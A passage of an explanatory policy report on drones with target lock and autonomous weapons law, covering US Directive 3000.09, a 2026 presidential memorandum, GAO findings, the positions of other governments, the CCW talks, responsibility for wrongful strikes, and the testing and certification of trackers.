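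The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch calls this a significant loophole. It also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. A legislative provision reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the Secretary of Defense to give notice of waivers. Notice would let outsiders see how often the review is waived, but it would not stop a waiver.

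### Testing, training and lost communications

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review, but they must still be tested. The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, regardless of how the armed service buys the weapon or whether the Pentagon's test office oversees it. The Army must therefore test the Switchblade even though it is not on that office's list. Changes made after the first operational tests require further checks that the safety features still work.

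The armed services must also certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement and use the weapon lawfully. Operators and commanders have to understand the weapon's limits under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. For a drone with target lock, the training should cover how jamming affects the wave-off and which scenes make the tracker switch objects. The screen must show clearly which actions the system will perform and which the operator must perform.

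The 2012 version of the directive required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not select and attack a new target by itself if its communications link failed. It could still attack a target that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 text does not repeat this rule, but it still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only targets selected by an operator. A drone designed to pick a new target after losing contact would therefore count as autonomous and would normally need senior approval.

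Another rule in the 2023 text could matter more after lock-on. Tests must give enough confidence that the weapon will complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. Suppose an operator marks a truck on an empty road, intending to attack it only there, and the truck drives into a village after the link fails. The drone cannot get new instructions, so it should end the attack. An ordinary tracker would keep following the truck, so designers would have to add a boundary or a time limit to comply.

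### What changed in 2026

President Trump issued a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that ordered an update of the directive, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to make the update and required a review every year. The update could change the 2023 rules described here.

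The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, but it does not call for a human in the loop. It defines controllable to mean that someone can watch what a system does and what results, and step in to correct problems. Nobody can do this for a drone whose only link has failed. A strict reading would therefore make link loss a bigger problem than it is under the 2023 directive, although the memorandum's main aim is to speed up the use of AI.

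American targeting doctrine is also becoming more open to autonomy. Bloomberg reports that the unpublished version approved in April suggests the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The document acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and the need for ethical guidelines, but does not provide those guidelines. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which describes current practice and goes further than the directive requires.

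Congress may add its own rules. In 2026, a Senate panel approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but committee approval alone does not make them law.

The Pentagon also has trouble carrying out its existing policies. The directive requires weapons with AI to follow the department's strategy for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that 29 of the strategy's 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts in February, and that a council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

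The GAO also surveyed officials working on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and several were at an early stage. But if nobody monitors a deployed target-recognition system, the army may not notice if it performs worse in a new area.

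### Other governments' policies

British policy also avoids a fixed rule about keeping a human in the loop. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 rulebook on AI calls for "appropriate human oversight", and its broader policy calls for "meaningful human control… through context-appropriate human involvement". A British operator might satisfy these by choosing a target before the link fails, but the wording does not make clear whether an approval given in ten seconds would be enough.

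Ukraine officially insists that a human decide whether to strike, though it has reportedly tested autonomous weapons. In the UN talks, it was among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol on such weapons, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

Russia has said at the same talks that existing law is enough and that each state should decide how its people control weapons. It counts limits on a weapon's targets, area and operating time as possible forms of control. On that view, programming a drone to fly to one petrol station and look for fuel tanks could count as human control, even if nobody could watch or stop the attack.

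China's position would allow nearly every drone now in use, although it sounds stricter. In a 2022 paper for the talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five features: they are lethal, work without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to expand their own functions beyond what people expect. A drone that keeps flying at a marked truck after losing its link has at most some of these features, so the ban would not cover it.

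### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 member states, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule.

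Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that in 2026 the CCW's expert group agreed on elements for a possible set of rules but did not settle whether they would be legally binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries then proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the negotiations.

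The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a compromise that goes further than continuing talks, because the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. But the states that blocked a binding mandate at the conference can also block a binding protocol in 2028.

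The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, regretted the outcome. It wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict and those that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, it has proposed since 2021 to limit the targets, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which armies use them. It has also proposed requiring human supervisors who can intervene in time.

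Support is broader in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in 2023 and another by 166 to 3 in 2024. In October 2026, 163 states in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a call to negotiate an instrument. The resolutions differed in content, so the totals do not show whether support rose or fell. They do not bind the states that voted against them. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines, but the states whose armies use the most drones might not join.

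### Would the new rules cover target lock?

Anews describes the weapons under discussion as ones that select and engage targets without human intervention in those functions. A drone with ordinary target lock would fall outside the rules because the operator selects the target and the software only carries out the attack. This would be true even if the link failed immediately after lock-on. A 2025 draft from the expert group similarly covered weapons that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention.

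The table compares how law and policy would likely treat several arrangements. The UN column is an interpretation of these descriptions, since governments have not agreed on a final text.

| How the drone attacks | US directive (2023) | Rules under discussion at the UN |
|---|---|---|
| Operator marks an object, and software follows it | Semi-autonomous | Probably outside |
| Software proposes an object, and the operator approves it | Semi-autonomous | Probably outside, but disputed if approval is automatic in practice |
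| Tracker switches to another vehicle by mistake | Semi-autonomous, with an unintended attack | Probably outside, as a malfunction |
| Software picks a new target when the link fails | Autonomous | Probably inside |
| Software chooses any matching target in an area | Autonomous | Inside |

The second row could become a large loophole, because a manufacturer could avoid the new rules by adding an approval button, even if operators press it every time. Governments could close it by requiring the person to have enough information and time to refuse. They would then have to decide how much is enough, the same question that has made "meaningful human control" so hard to define.

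Target lock would still be subject to existing law, because distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every weapon. The new rules could still help indirectly. If a protocol restricted drones that choose a new target after losing contact, manufacturers would have to show which drones can do this, and a change made through a software update would be harder to hide.

### Who answers for a wrongful strike?

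Several people and institutions may be responsible for the same strike, in different ways.

| Who | Possible basis for responsibility | What an inquiry would usually have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Committing a war crime | The operator meant to attack civilians or knew the target was civilian |
| Commander | Ordering the crime, or failing to prevent or punish it | The commander gave the order, or knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes and did not act |
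| State | Violations by its armed forces | The strike broke the law and the state's forces carried it out |
| Manufacturer | A defective product or a broken contract | A fault in the weapon caused the harm, and no legal immunity applies |

An honest mistake is usually not a war crime. An operator who mistakes a farm truck for an army truck after a careful check did not intend to attack civilians. Recklessness is harder to classify. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that a reckless attack on civilians could be a crime, but the International Criminal Court's rules generally require intent and knowledge. A drone operator who attacks the first moving vehicle without checking who is inside, as some crews in Kherson apparently did, might therefore be guilty under the tribunal's standard but not under the ICC's.

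Commanders can be responsible for their own decisions as well as for their subordinates' crimes. A commander who sends drones to lock on from 2,000 metres over a busy road, knowing that jamming will cut the link, may have failed to take precautions even if every operator followed orders. In Just Security's example, drones hunt tanks from a formation that has scattered. If they hit the wrong vehicles, it is less clear whether the commander is responsible for having approved the original formation as a target.

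A state is responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation for violations, even if no individual is found guilty. This matters when mistakes are spread across a team, as in the Kabul strike. But states seldom admit violations, and victims often have no court that can order a state to pay.

Manufacturers are harder to hold liable, at least in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military suppliers from many product liability claims if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications and the equipment met them. The supplier must also have warned the government about any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. A company that hid its tracker's tendency to switch from one vehicle to another might lose this protection.

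### The records an inquiry needs

An operator's account of a strike may be honest and still wrong about what was on the screen. To find out who made which mistake, investigators would need:

- the video as the operator saw it, including the delay, any labels and the tracker's box;
- the times of the tap, the arming command, the loss of the link and any wave-off;
- the software version, its confidence scores and its known faults;
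- the orders and intelligence that the crew received, and who approved the attack;
- footage from another camera of the target before and after impact.

After a link failure, the most important part of the record may be missing, because the ground station stops receiving video and the explosion usually destroys anything stored on the drone. If the drone loses contact 40 seconds before impact, investigators cannot tell from the station's record whether it stayed on the operator's target or switched to another. A second drone watching from a distance could record those seconds.

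The 2023 directive requires that the relevant personnel be able to audit the technology and data behind these weapons, but it does not list the files a crew must save after each strike. An army could make saving specific files a condition of using the weapons. It would also need to keep those files away from the unit under investigation, since a commander has a motive to get rid of a video that shows a bad decision.

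### Certification before purchase

Existing rules leave much of the testing to the armed service that wants the weapon. A stricter system would let an army buy an attack drone only after an independent body had certified its performance. The certificate could state the shortest distance at which a wave-off works, how often the tracker switches targets, and what the drone does when it loses its link. AeroVironment's published material omits the minimum wave-off distance, so even that figure would help a buyer. The army would also have this information before signing a contract, when it has more bargaining power than after training its crews.

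Showing that serious errors are rare takes many tests. A tracker that switched targets in 1% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of completing 299 independent trials without a switch. A tester who wanted 95% confidence that the true rate was below 1% would therefore need 299 trials with no switches. For a limit of 5%, 59 would be enough. Testers could avoid destroying a weapon in each trial by using unarmed drones that steer away at the last moment. But the trials would need to include traffic, smoke, similar vehicles and jamming, because 299 dives at a lone truck in a field would be weak evidence of how the tracker performs in a town.

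Software updates are a bigger difficulty. NORDA Dynamics extended its module's lock distance from 400 to 2,000 metres within five versions, and a certificate for the first version would have been useless for the fifth. Repeating every test after every change could delay improvements that crews need, including ones that make the tracker safer. The certifying body could instead test minor updates on recorded video and require new test flights when the software gains longer range, new types of target or the ability to choose targets by itself.

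In a war, a government would probably allow exceptions, much as the American directive allows waivers of senior review. A temporary approval could still limit an untested drone to isolated military targets and expire unless the army supplied results from combat.

A certificate also covers only the conditions the testers tried. If a drone was certified for one operator and one target, a commander could wrongly trust it in a raid with five targets. Certification would therefore have to test trained operators with realistic workloads and video, and specify how many drones each operator may handle.
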